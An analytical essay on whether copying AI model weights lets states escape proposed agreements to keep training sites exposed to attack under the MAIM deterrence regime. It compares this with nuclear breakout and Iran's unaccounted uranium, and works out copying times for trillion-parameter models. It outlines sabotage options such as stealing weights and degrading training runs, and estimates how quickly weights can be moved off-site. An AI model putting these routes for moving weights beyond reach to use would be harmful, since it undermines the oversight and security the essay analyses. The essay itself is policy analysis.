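# Copying model weights as a way out of agreements that keep AI training sites exposed

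## Exposed training sites, model weights and the argument in outline

An exposure agreement is an understanding between rival states not to bury, fortify or hide the large sites where they train artificial intelligence (AI) models. No states have made one. The idea comes from strategists who expect advanced AI to upset the military balance and want each state to keep the ability to disable a rival's most dangerous project before the rival can finish it. The agreement would be part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025).

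One objection is that a trained model is a file, which its owner can copy to a foreign or secret server. An attack on the training site would then destroy buildings, chips and perhaps the next model, but not the existing one. If so, two states could fully comply with an exposure agreement and still each hold a model that the other fears and cannot destroy.

### Why training needs a site and yields a file

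Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long, fixed sequences of multiplications and additions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. The weights are the numbers used in the multiplications, and they start out random. In training, chips run the network on an enormous amount of data, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, calculate a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and make those changes. They repeat this until the network is useful. Developers usually then adjust the weights further, in a stage called post-training, so that the model follows instructions or reasons better. Along the way they save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume after a fault.

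Inference means running the finished network to get outputs, without changing its weights. A running instance is a copy of the model loaded on chips and able to answer requests. From one file of weights, the owner can run as many instances as they have chips for.

Training a model takes far more arithmetic than using it to produce a reply, which is called inference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the network uses for each token (a word or a fragment of one) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token. For example, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for training. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would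 take 17 days if they lost no time in communicating. A thousand-token reply from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of arithmetic for one chip. In practice, inference is slower because the weights have to be moved through memory, and a large model does not fit on one chip.

Published estimates for real systems show the same gap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) to train, but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. During training, the chips have to exchange corrections to the weights continually, so developers pack them together and join them with fast links. The resulting site uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Barnett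 notes that the vast majority of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres.

Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading openly published models total around one terabyte, which is the size of a trillion weights at one byte each and fits on an ordinary portable drive. The weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND, an American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they embody its spending on data, algorithms and computing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), in a scenario about stolen weights, quotes a passage saying that whoever acquires them could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The qualification "in some cases" matters because the weights are useless without chips to run the model.

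This contrast between a huge site and a small file depends on present methods and may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many locations will at some point make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Barnett collects estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given level of ability is falling, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If training shrank or scattered in this way, exposure agreements would fail even without copying, because there would be no large site left to expose.

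### The proposal to keep rivals' projects vulnerable

Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the three published their paper. Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might develop weapons fast enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival could not rely on assurances of good conduct, so it would be strongly tempted to sabotage the project first.

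They worry most about the route they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this a red line. If a state had a huge fleet of AIs engineering their successors without human help, they argue, a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting the work. They expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave the rival time to act.

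A state that wanted to act would climb a ladder of escalating measures:

- Espionage is the bottom rung: spying on developers' communications, personal devices and facilities.
- Covert sabotage follows. Agents steal weights, degrade training runs or make GPUs fail more often. Insiders can tamper with the training data.
- Overt cyberattacks come next, for instance on the cooling systems of a data centre or on a nearby power plant.
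- Kinetic attacks strike the data centre physically. The paper calls them "likely unnecessary", in a passage that Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quotes, but it still advises states to build in remote places so that a strike would harm fewer bystanders.
- Broader hostilities, at the top, threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating in steps gives the project's owner repeated chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. A developer may also mistake covert sabotage for bad luck, because training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes.

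The argument assumes that the owner cannot protect the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that nobody can protect a very large one at reasonable cost, and Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and the buildings that hold it are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would spend time and money that its competitors were putting into better models.

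That expense may not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, so the paper also draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited the defences each could build against the other's missiles. The reasoning was that each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. If one side could shoot down most of what the other fired back, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other, seeing those defences being built, would have reason to strike sooner or build more missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw a parallel with AI sites and recommend "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications".

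The parallel is limited because the ABM Treaty ultimately left cities and their people open to attack, and nobody can make a spare copy of a city. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on preemption. MAIM threatens to stop the dangerous project, so it succeeds only to the extent that an attack does stop it. A state may be sure that it can hit a building without being sure that the building still contains the only copy of what it wants to destroy. The analogy gives good reasons for leaving a target undefended, but it assumes that the target stays where it is.

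### What an exposure agreement would have to contain

"Formal understandings" could mean anything from a joint statement to a treaty with inspectors. The fullest short list of what they might contain comes from an unnamed defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's sceptical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The commenter suggests that states that prefer mutual vulnerability might agree to centralise their computing even after technology lets them disperse it. They would disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing, and would not harden it against attack. The commenter thinks a state could impose some of this without the other's consent, for example by threatening to attack any large underground data centre still under construction, but the rest needs both sides to agree.

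Such an agreement would need to define the sites it covers, presumably by their computing power or electricity supply, and list the protections it rules out. It would also need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, because neither side wants to attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. For verification, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw on the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also propose checks on the location of individual chips and inspections by AI systems, which could confirm that a project stays within declared limits without showing the inspecting state any proprietary code.

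An agreement to keep training sites exposed can restrict burial more easily than it can restrict security. Burying a data centre protects it against foreign militaries and hardly anyone else, while good computer security and careful staff vetting also keep out criminals and terrorists who want the weights. The commenter defending MAIM says mutual vulnerability could erode if projects become harder to spy on or steal weights from. Read literally, a duty to stay exposed would then oblige a state to leave its weights within reach of thieves. RAND urges the reverse, security investments well beyond what AI companies are on course to make. An agreement could perhaps ban armour and burial and leave computer security alone, but rivals would then lose the least conspicuous ways to interfere with a project and be left with the violent ones.

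Today's training sites are physically exposed, but no government has promised to keep them that way, and some recent policy advice favours deterring attacks on them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, lists the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. The strategy it proposes would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions if another state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure, so it would punish the acts that MAIM relies on. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), meanwhile, considers it plausible that states will target clusters of data centres that train or serve military AI, much as Cold War planners targeted airfields and missile silos. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the procedures by which the superpowers learned to manage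 nuclear danger still have no counterpart for AI more advanced than humans.

### The copying argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows. The title after each step names the section that examines it.

1. Exposure restrains a state by leaving its rival able to destroy what matters. (*What an attack on an exposed site would still destroy*)
2. The owner can copy a finished model off the site within hours. (*How long it takes to copy a frontier model*)
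3. The owner can use the copy elsewhere. (*What a concealed copy can do and the chips it needs*)
4. The rival cannot find or destroy every copy. (*Whether copies can be counted, confined or shown to be deleted*)
5. Therefore exposure restrains future training, and does not restrain the use of models that already exist. (*What the copying argument establishes and what it leaves open*)

Nobody appears to have published this argument whole. Several authors have made parts of it, mostly while arguing about something else. The first premise restates the logic of MAIM as its proposers give it. For the second, Barnett gives the file size and says that weights are easy to copy, but does not give a copying time. Wildeford and Delaney observe that current AIs exist as weight files which China could probably steal if it wanted to, and that a developer could move training to another facility after losing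 the first. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the related point that a developer whose training run has been sabotaged can go back to the last good version. Any backup kept away from the site would allow the same recovery after a missile strike.

The third premise rests on the gap between the many chips needed to train a model and the few needed to run it. Barnett states the fourth most strongly, arguing that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even if it has deleted them all. Ordinary training makes this harder to prove because it spreads many copies and checkpoints over many chips. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", but they are referring to the difficulty of judging who is ahead, so their remark supports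 the fourth premise only indirectly.

Barnett comes closest to making the full argument. He concludes that governments can restrain training far more easily than inference, and should therefore prevent dangerous models from being created. But he is considering an international ban on training above a set amount of computing, with monitored data centres and with military force only as an extreme means of enforcement. His reasoning does not depend on whether rivals keep their sites open to attack. The copying argument combines his conclusion with the MAIM proposal.

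"Within hours" in the second premise matters only if the owner waits for a crisis before copying the weights. An owner who made a backup last month doesn't need to copy them quickly. "What matters" in the first premise could mean the existing model or the capacity to build its successor, and a strike on an exposed site affects the two very differently. Defenders of MAIM can reply that they always meant the successor, since the regime is supposed to stop a project before it reaches superintelligence. They could then accept the conclusion without weakening their position much, provided that the last model finished before the attack is not itself the dangerous one.

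Whether the copying argument works depends mostly on what "use" means in the third premise. A few engineers who consult a hidden model are using it, and so is a state that continuously runs thousands of instances to automate AI research. The engineers need only a handful of chips, while the state needs a great many, along with the buildings, power and cooling to run them. The state's use is the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. The argument could therefore hold for small uses of a model but fail for the large ones that MAIM is meant to prevent.

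## What breakout time means for a file

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb, which is only one stage of making the bomb. An owner who can copy a finished model within hours, by analogy, seems to have a breakout time of almost nothing, but would still have to complete the other stages of using the model where a rival can't attack it.

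### The nuclear measure and what it leaves out

Uranium needs a high share of one isotope, uranium-235, to sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium as a gas. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Analysts usually take 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first bomb, which is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

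Breakout time therefore depends on how many centrifuges a state has, how good they are, and how much enriched uranium it already holds. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of enriching it to weapons grade, so a state with a stock at 20 per cent has done most of the work before it begins a breakout.

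In October 2013 Wendy Sherman, then a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that Iran would need as much as a year to produce a nuclear weapon, according to a congressional text that USNI News published. According to the same text, producing enough weapons-grade uranium would have taken two to three months of that year. The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, raised the time needed for the uranium to at least a year by limiting Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges and a stock equivalent to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time needed for the uranium at "probably less than one week".

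Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later explained that the negotiators wanted a year so that other countries would have enough time to respond if Iran moved to build weapons. Whether a breakout time is long or short therefore depends on how much time others need to notice, decide and act.

The estimate covers only the time needed to produce the enriched gas. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the explosive device around it and fit the device to a missile. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought these other steps would take about a year. They assumed that Iran could do this work while it was enriching, so they estimated about one year for the whole project rather than two. The Congressional Research Service also quotes two official estimates from the spring of 2022. By then Iran could have produced the uranium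 in as little as a week, but the other steps would still have taken about a year, so the total time needed for a bomb was about the same as before.

A single bomb is also an odd threshold for breakout time. The Arms Control Association argues that one weapon of an untested design is not an effective deterrent and that Iran would be unlikely to risk being attacked to get it. A state that wanted several weapons would need more uranium, which would take longer and give others a better chance of noticing.

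All these figures assume that Iran would use the plants it had declared to the IAEA. American officials long thought it more likely to use a secret plant, because inspectors would almost certainly detect an attempt at a declared one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. Analysts call the covert route "sneak-out", to distinguish it from open breakout. A sneak-out may take longer than a breakout, since the state has to build and supply a hidden plant. But its rivals get no warning until they find the plant, so a one-year breakout time does not protect them.

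### Iran's missing uranium

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. After the attacks, it was unclear what had happened to the uranium that the plants had already enriched.

The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, states that the agency can give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote in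 its next available report, of 13 November 2026, that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched stock more than a year earlier. This is the unbroken record of where material is, which inspectors keep using visits, seals and cameras. Without it, Grossi wrote, the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing from peaceful use. He told the agency's board the following week that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

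None of this is evidence that Iran has removed the uranium. In March 2026 Grossi said that almost half of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan and was probably still there, according to Crellin (2026). The tunnels were the only target that seemed to have escaped serious damage. In an interview the next month, reported in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief*, he called that location a "best estimate" because inspectors had not been able to check.

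On 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, a satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into the Isfahan tunnels. Balluffier (2026), in *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*, found that some experts thought the cargo might be highly enriched uranium, while others suspected that Iran was sending a signal or staging a deception. Iran has since collapsed tunnels and mined the entrances, according to a CNN report cited by Crissy (2026) in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*. That makes it harder for anyone to remove or destroy the uranium, and it may help Iran claim that it can't reach the material either.

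The attackers wrecked the plants but could not show that they had dealt with what the plants had produced. They also lost their best source of information, the inspectors who had visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then, although the United States, Britain, France and Germany insist that no technical obstacle prevents their return. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from Iran's refusal to admit inspectors rather than from any great skill at hiding things. A state that bombed a rival's data centre would similarly risk ending whatever inspections the two had agreed.

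However, the stock is not yet a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent without working centrifuges is roughly like model weights without chips. Both are valuable and far along in the process, but neither can yet be used for what their owners' rivals fear most.

### Why weights are harder to account for than uranium

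Uranium is finite, and inspectors can weigh it. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. With perfect recovery, Iran could turn this stock into 294 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent, which is fewer than twelve of the IAEA's 25-kilogram quantities. Dividing the material among ten tunnels would not increase the total. If Iran removed a container from Isfahan, an inspector with the earlier records could find the shortfall there.

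Copying weights leaves no shortfall, because the original file stays in place, intact, and every copy is complete. An inspector who returned to Isfahan and accounted for all 440.9 kilograms would know that the declared stock was intact, but finding a model's weights where the owner had declared them would not show whether other copies existed.

States can also reverse enrichment under supervision. Under an interim agreement of 2013, Iran diluted its 20 per cent uranium or converted it to another form, which lengthened its breakout time. The United States and Iran planned something similar in a memorandum of June 2026, according to the Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran would have diluted its stock on site while the IAEA watched, but three weeks after the memorandum was agreed,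 President Trump declared it over. Weights have no equivalent, because deleting one copy does not affect the others.

In this respect, weights are more like know-how than uranium. State Department officials said that even if Iran had returned to the limits of the 2015 deal, its breakout time would have stayed below a year, because its engineers had since learned to run better centrifuges. Nobody could take that knowledge away from them. But know-how spreads slowly, through training and practice, whereas a copied file is complete as soon as it arrives.

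The Iranian case therefore probably understates how hard it would be to account for weights after an attack. Inspectors had years of records and were looking for a heavy, radioactive material, yet they still could not say where it was. But the case doesn't support the idea that whoever keeps the product keeps the capability. Nearly eighteen months after the first strikes, nobody had shown publicly that Iran had made anything from the surviving uranium.

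### Time to a safe copy and time to protected use

For AI, breakout time can run from the decision to leave an agreed limit until the owner has the forbidden capability. That capability might mean having the weights or running them. The first is measured by the time to a safe copy, which ends when the weights exist somewhere a rival cannot reach. The second is measured by the time to protected use, which ends only when the copy is working out of the rival's reach, on as many chips as its purpose requires.

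"Near-instant breakout" fairly describes the time it takes to get a safe copy. Copying takes hours at most if the copying argument is right, and no time is needed if the owner already has a current backup in a safe place. An agreement probably could not do much to lengthen that time. The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time to a year by restricting the centrifuges and uranium that Iran would have needed. Copying a file takes only ordinary storage and a cable or a vehicle, and no state would accept limits on those. A rival might not notice the copying either, because AI companies move large files all the time.

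The time to protected use depends on more things. Suppose that copying takes C, that S is the time needed to get enough chips, power and cooling working at a protected site, and that L is the time needed to load the model there and make it run reliably. The owner can copy the file and prepare the site at the same time, so

time to protected use = the longer of C and S, plus L.

This has the same form as the American estimate for Iran, in which enrichment and the other work on the weapon went on in parallel and the slower of the two set the date. If, for illustration, copying takes six hours, the site takes ten months and loading takes a week, protected use is a little over ten months away. Cutting the copying time to one minute would make no difference, because the owner would still be waiting for the site. If the protected site already exists and has idle chips, S is zero and the owner needs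 only a week and six hours.

So anyone who claims that a state could move its use of a model to safety almost instantly has to show that enough chips and buildings are already in place. How many are needed depends on the purpose. An existing server room may be enough for a few engineers to consult the model, in which case S is close to zero. If the state wants to automate AI research, S could be months or years. The same file can therefore have a breakout time of hours for the first purpose and years for the second. Measuring breakout time only until the first instance answers its first question would repeat the mistake of counting a single untested bomb.

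The distinction between breakout and sneak-out matters here too. An owner might spend two years secretly building a protected data centre and then send the weights there in an afternoon. Breakout took hours if measured from the start of copying, but two years if measured from the start of construction. The longer measure is more useful to a rival, because a large building site gives off far more signs than a file transfer and the rival still has time to respond. It also dates the breach correctly if the exposure agreement covers every large AI site, since the owner broke the agreement by building a concealed one. If the agreement covers only sites used for training, the same building may be legal as long as the owner uses it only for inference.

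### Four copies that test the definition

A party breaks out of an agreement when it decides to abandon a limit in force and gains a capability that the limit forbids. If the agreement restricts buildings but has no terms on weights, copying weights is not breakout, even if it changes the military balance. The parties could add terms on weights, and four ordinary situations show what those terms would have to settle.

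Suppose first that a state put a copy of its best model in a vault a year before it signed. This was not a breakout, because no agreement was in force, but the state's time to a safe copy for that model is zero from the agreement's first day. By default the copy is a lawful reserve, though the parties could agree otherwise, since arms-control agreements often cover what states already have. The IAEA's safeguards agreements require governments to declare their whole inventory of certain nuclear materials, and the 2015 deal set a ceiling that applied to uranium Iran had enriched before it signed. An AI agreement could similarly require an initial declaration, in which each party lists its models above some level of ability and every place that holds their weights. A state that left out the vault would then be in breach for making a false declaration, not for breaking out. The copy's advantage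 would also fade as the state developed newer models, because it would have to copy each of them while the agreement was in force.

Commercial copies are harder to classify. AI companies serve customers from data centres in several countries, and a data centre that runs a model must have its weights. A copy sent abroad to serve customers is doing the everyday work the company trained the model for, so it is neither breakout nor a reserve. Yet it can greatly shorten the time to protected use. If the rival is unwilling to bomb the host country, the owner only has to move the chips from serving customers to other work. Civilian enrichment poses the same problem, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Nuclear safeguards permit the material but prohibit its diversion from peaceful use. A comparable rule for AI would permit the foreign copy but limit what it may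 be used for and how many chips it may run on. Breakout would then begin when the owner diverted the chips to forbidden work. The parties would need a way to tell that work apart from ordinary customers' requests, which run on the same hardware with the same file.

A sealed backup that nobody runs is the clearest example of a lawful reserve. Any sensible company keeps one in case of fire or equipment failure, and few owners would sign an agreement that forbade it. The backup reduces the time to a safe copy to zero but does not change S, the time needed to prepare a protected site. The deciding rule would distinguish storing weights from running them, so owners could keep backups, but loading one onto chips at a protected site would count as breakout.

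Inspectors would learn more from watching the places where a copy of the weights could run than from sealing the backup. Grossi told reporters in April 2026 that his teams had sealed some 440 kilograms of Iran's uranium on their last visit and now needed to check that the seals had held, according to UN News (2026). An intact seal on a uranium container is good evidence that the uranium is still inside and therefore not somewhere else, but on a storage drive it is evidence only that nobody has opened that drive, because the weights could also have been copied elsewhere.

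A copy held by an ally involves a second government, which may not have signed any agreement. The copy may be safe even in an unprotected building, because the rival would have to attack another country to destroy it and might end up at war with an alliance. If the ally only stores the file, the copy is a reserve kept abroad. If the ally runs the model for itself, the owner has spread the capability to another state but has not broken out. The owner has broken out if the ally runs the model on a large scale on the owner's behalf, because the owner then gets the protected use it had promised to do without.

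The parties would need a rule on transfers to distinguish between these possibilities. They could ban transfers outright, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from giving their weapons to anyone else. But a ban on sending weights abroad would also stop companies from serving customers in allied countries from local data centres, so governments with large AI exports would probably resist it. A narrower rule would let the ally keep the copy but count any chips the ally ran for the owner towards the owner's limit.

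## How long it takes to copy a frontier model

Copying time depends on file size and transfer speed. A model whose size is public can be copied in a few hours at most over an ordinary business connection, so the second premise of the copying argument holds easily. For many models, copying time hardly matters, because the owner made copies at other sites long before any crisis.

### Size and transfer time

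The size of a model's weights is

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the individual weights, and the bits per parameter are the precision at which the developer stores each one. Sixteen bits is common in training. For everyday service developers often round the weights to eight or four bits, which shrinks the file at some cost in accuracy. The time to send the file is

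transfer time in seconds = size in bits ÷ usable bandwidth in bits per second

Usable bandwidth is the data rate left for the transfer after other traffic and network overhead, so it is always below the link's advertised speed.

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its developer, the French company Mistral AI, put the weights online on 29 October 2026 (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which at eight bits each fill 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Sending them takes 2 hours 20 minutes at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, 14 minutes at ten gigabits and 84 seconds at a hundred. *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on training across distant machines, gives speeds of 1 to 10 gigabits a second for links between cloud providers and 100 to 800 for links inside a tightly coupled cluster. Copying the weights to another site would therefore realistically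 take between 14 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes.

The released files match the formula fairly well. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), the official eight-bit version is slightly more than a terabyte. The four-bit version is about 610 gigabytes, rather than the 525 the formula gives. The excess is probably because four-bit formats also store scaling factors for small groups of weights, and developers usually keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The files for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to 958.52 gigabytes on the day of release, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025).

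Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. When the company announced it, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* predicted it would become the largest known model with published weights. A third-party repackaging, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, totals about 1.56 terabytes at roughly four bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 in a file only about 1.6 times as large, because developers have been using fewer bits per parameter as they add parameters.

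Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best models, so the last two rows of the table use a hypothetical model five times the size of Mistral Large 4.

| Model and precision | File size | At 1 gigabit/s | At 10 gigabits/s | At 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 0.61 TB | 1 h 21 min | 8 min | 49 s |
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1.05 TB | 2 h 20 min | 14 min | 84 s |
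| Kimi K3, about 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 3 h 28 min | 21 min | 2 min |
| Five times Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 5.25 TB | 11 h 40 min | 70 min | 7 min |
| Five times Mistral Large 4, 16 bits | 10.5 TB | 23 h 20 min | 2 h 20 min | 14 min |

The secrecy about the size of closed models makes little difference to the conclusion. A ten-gigabit-per-second link at full speed carries 108 terabytes a day. At eight bits per parameter, a model would need more than about 108 trillion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as Mistral Large 4, to take longer than a day to copy over that link.

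An owner could also carry the file by hand. Suppose that a two-terabyte portable drive writes and reads one gigabyte a second and that the journey takes five hours. Writing Mistral Large 4 to the drive takes about 17 minutes, and reading it off at the other end takes another 17, so the whole trip takes a little over five and a half hours. A network link of about 420 megabits a second would transfer the file in the same time. The model five times larger needs three drives. If the owner fills them at the same time, the trip takes about six hours, half as long as sending the file at one gigabit a second. Limits on network traffic alone would therefore add little to an owner's copying time.

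### Transfers that developers have timed

Developers routinely copy whole models between machines because reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, depends on it. The model attempts a batch of problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights so that better attempts become more likely. Many developers run the attempts on separate chips, which need the new weights after each round of adjustment. Expensive hardware sits idle until the weights arrive, so engineers have worked hard to speed up transfers and have published their timings.

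*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) provides the measurement closest to an owner's long-distance copy, because the weights travelled over the internet. The authors' company, Prime Intellect, trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Its own cluster adjusted the weights, while volunteers' machines around the world ran the model's attempts at training problems. The cluster sent each new version of the weights to relay servers in pieces, and the volunteers' machines started downloading before the relays had the whole file. Each machine then reassembled the file, computed a checksum (a short number that changes if any part of the file does) and discarded the copy if its checksum differed from the cluster's.

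Sending 62 gigabytes to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits a second. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would take just under four hours, and the model five times larger would take about 20 hours. A company sending files between two professional data centres should be faster, because the 14-minute average includes volunteers with slow connections. In the shorter of the project's two main runs, the first finished work came back about ten minutes after the broadcast ended. Where the software is already installed and working, loading a model and putting it to use can take minutes.

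Copying a model within a single cluster takes seconds. Moonshot AI reports that its *checkpoint engine*, a program that replaces the weights of a model already loaded for inference, updates Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. Engineers quoted by the aggregator Feedbagel moved the same model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. That requires at least six trillion bits a second in total, which is possible because hundreds of chips send and receive at once over a network built for the purpose. These figures show how quickly weights can spread through a protected site after they arrive, though neither measures a copy to another country.

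The link matters more between clusters. *ROSE* (2026) measured transfers from one GPU machine to another in a separate cluster, over 200-gigabit Ethernet and 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a fast networking standard that is uncommon between data centres. Some transfers took as long as 145 seconds even over InfiniBand, and the time grew quickly with the size of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) tested links between data centres. Under an older method, every GPU at the far end fetched its own weights over the shared link and waited 7.8 seconds. TensorHub sent the weights over the link only to the first running copy, which took 2.5 seconds, and the other copies fetched them from it locally. Each copy fitted on two GPUs, so the model was small, and a trillion-parameter model would take much longer. But whatever the model's size, an owner who wants a thousand running instances abroad has to send the weights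 there only once.

The same principle helps when the receiving machines are scattered. In *ECHO-2* (2026), the machines forwarded pieces of the file to one another while still receiving the rest. The time to reach 90 per cent of them stayed nearly constant as their number grew, even though the source could send only 300 to 800 megabits a second.

### Copies that ordinary service has already made

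*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how deploying a model commercially spreads its weights. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is in service, finished copies sit for long periods in the memory of chips in many places. Many of those chips are in cloud companies' data centres, so developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have no physical control over them.

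Mistral's releases show how quickly a model can be copied. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3 a major new open source AI model* lists Amazon Bedrock, Azure Foundry, IBM WatsonX and Together AI among the services that offered Mistral Large 3 and related smaller models at release. Lautier writes in *Mistral Large 4* that Microsoft was the first cloud company to serve Large 4. Mistral also publishes its weights, and Pierre Stock, a Mistral executive, presents the resulting spread as an advantage to customers. He told Journal du Net, in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, that cutting off access is much harder when copies of the weights are all over the internet.

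The copying argument concerns closed models, whose owners keep the weights to themselves. Exposure agreements are not really about published models, since a rival can download those too. If a closed model already serves customers from data centres abroad, its owner may already have a safe copy there.

Some models leave the training site before they are finished. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that sends each new version of the weights to every GPU in a separate inference fleet. The training and inference chips share a fast connection and may well be in the same place, where one attack could hit both. *TensorHub*, however, was written for developers who borrow idle inference chips in another data centre. A second site then routinely holds a recent version of the model during post-training.

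Copying time therefore matters most for a new model that its owner has not yet deployed, perhaps because it is too dangerous to sell. Such a model may exist only at the training site and wherever the owner keeps backups. It is also the model that a rival would most want to destroy. But the owner can send a backup off-site every night, so that an attack would destroy at most a day's changes to the weights. The rival would then have to strike within hours of a breakthrough, which it might not have noticed.

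### Software, tools and staff

Model weights are unusable without a program that loads them onto chips, takes in requests and returns outputs. For published models, that program is free. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* gives public instructions for serving a model of 675 billion parameters with a widely used open-source program, including one setting that saves memory and another that raises total output but slows replies. Developers of closed models often write their own program, but it is far smaller than the weights and can be copied along with them. The program adds time mainly if the new site's chips differ from those it was written for, because engineers then have to rewrite and test the parts that depend on the hardware.

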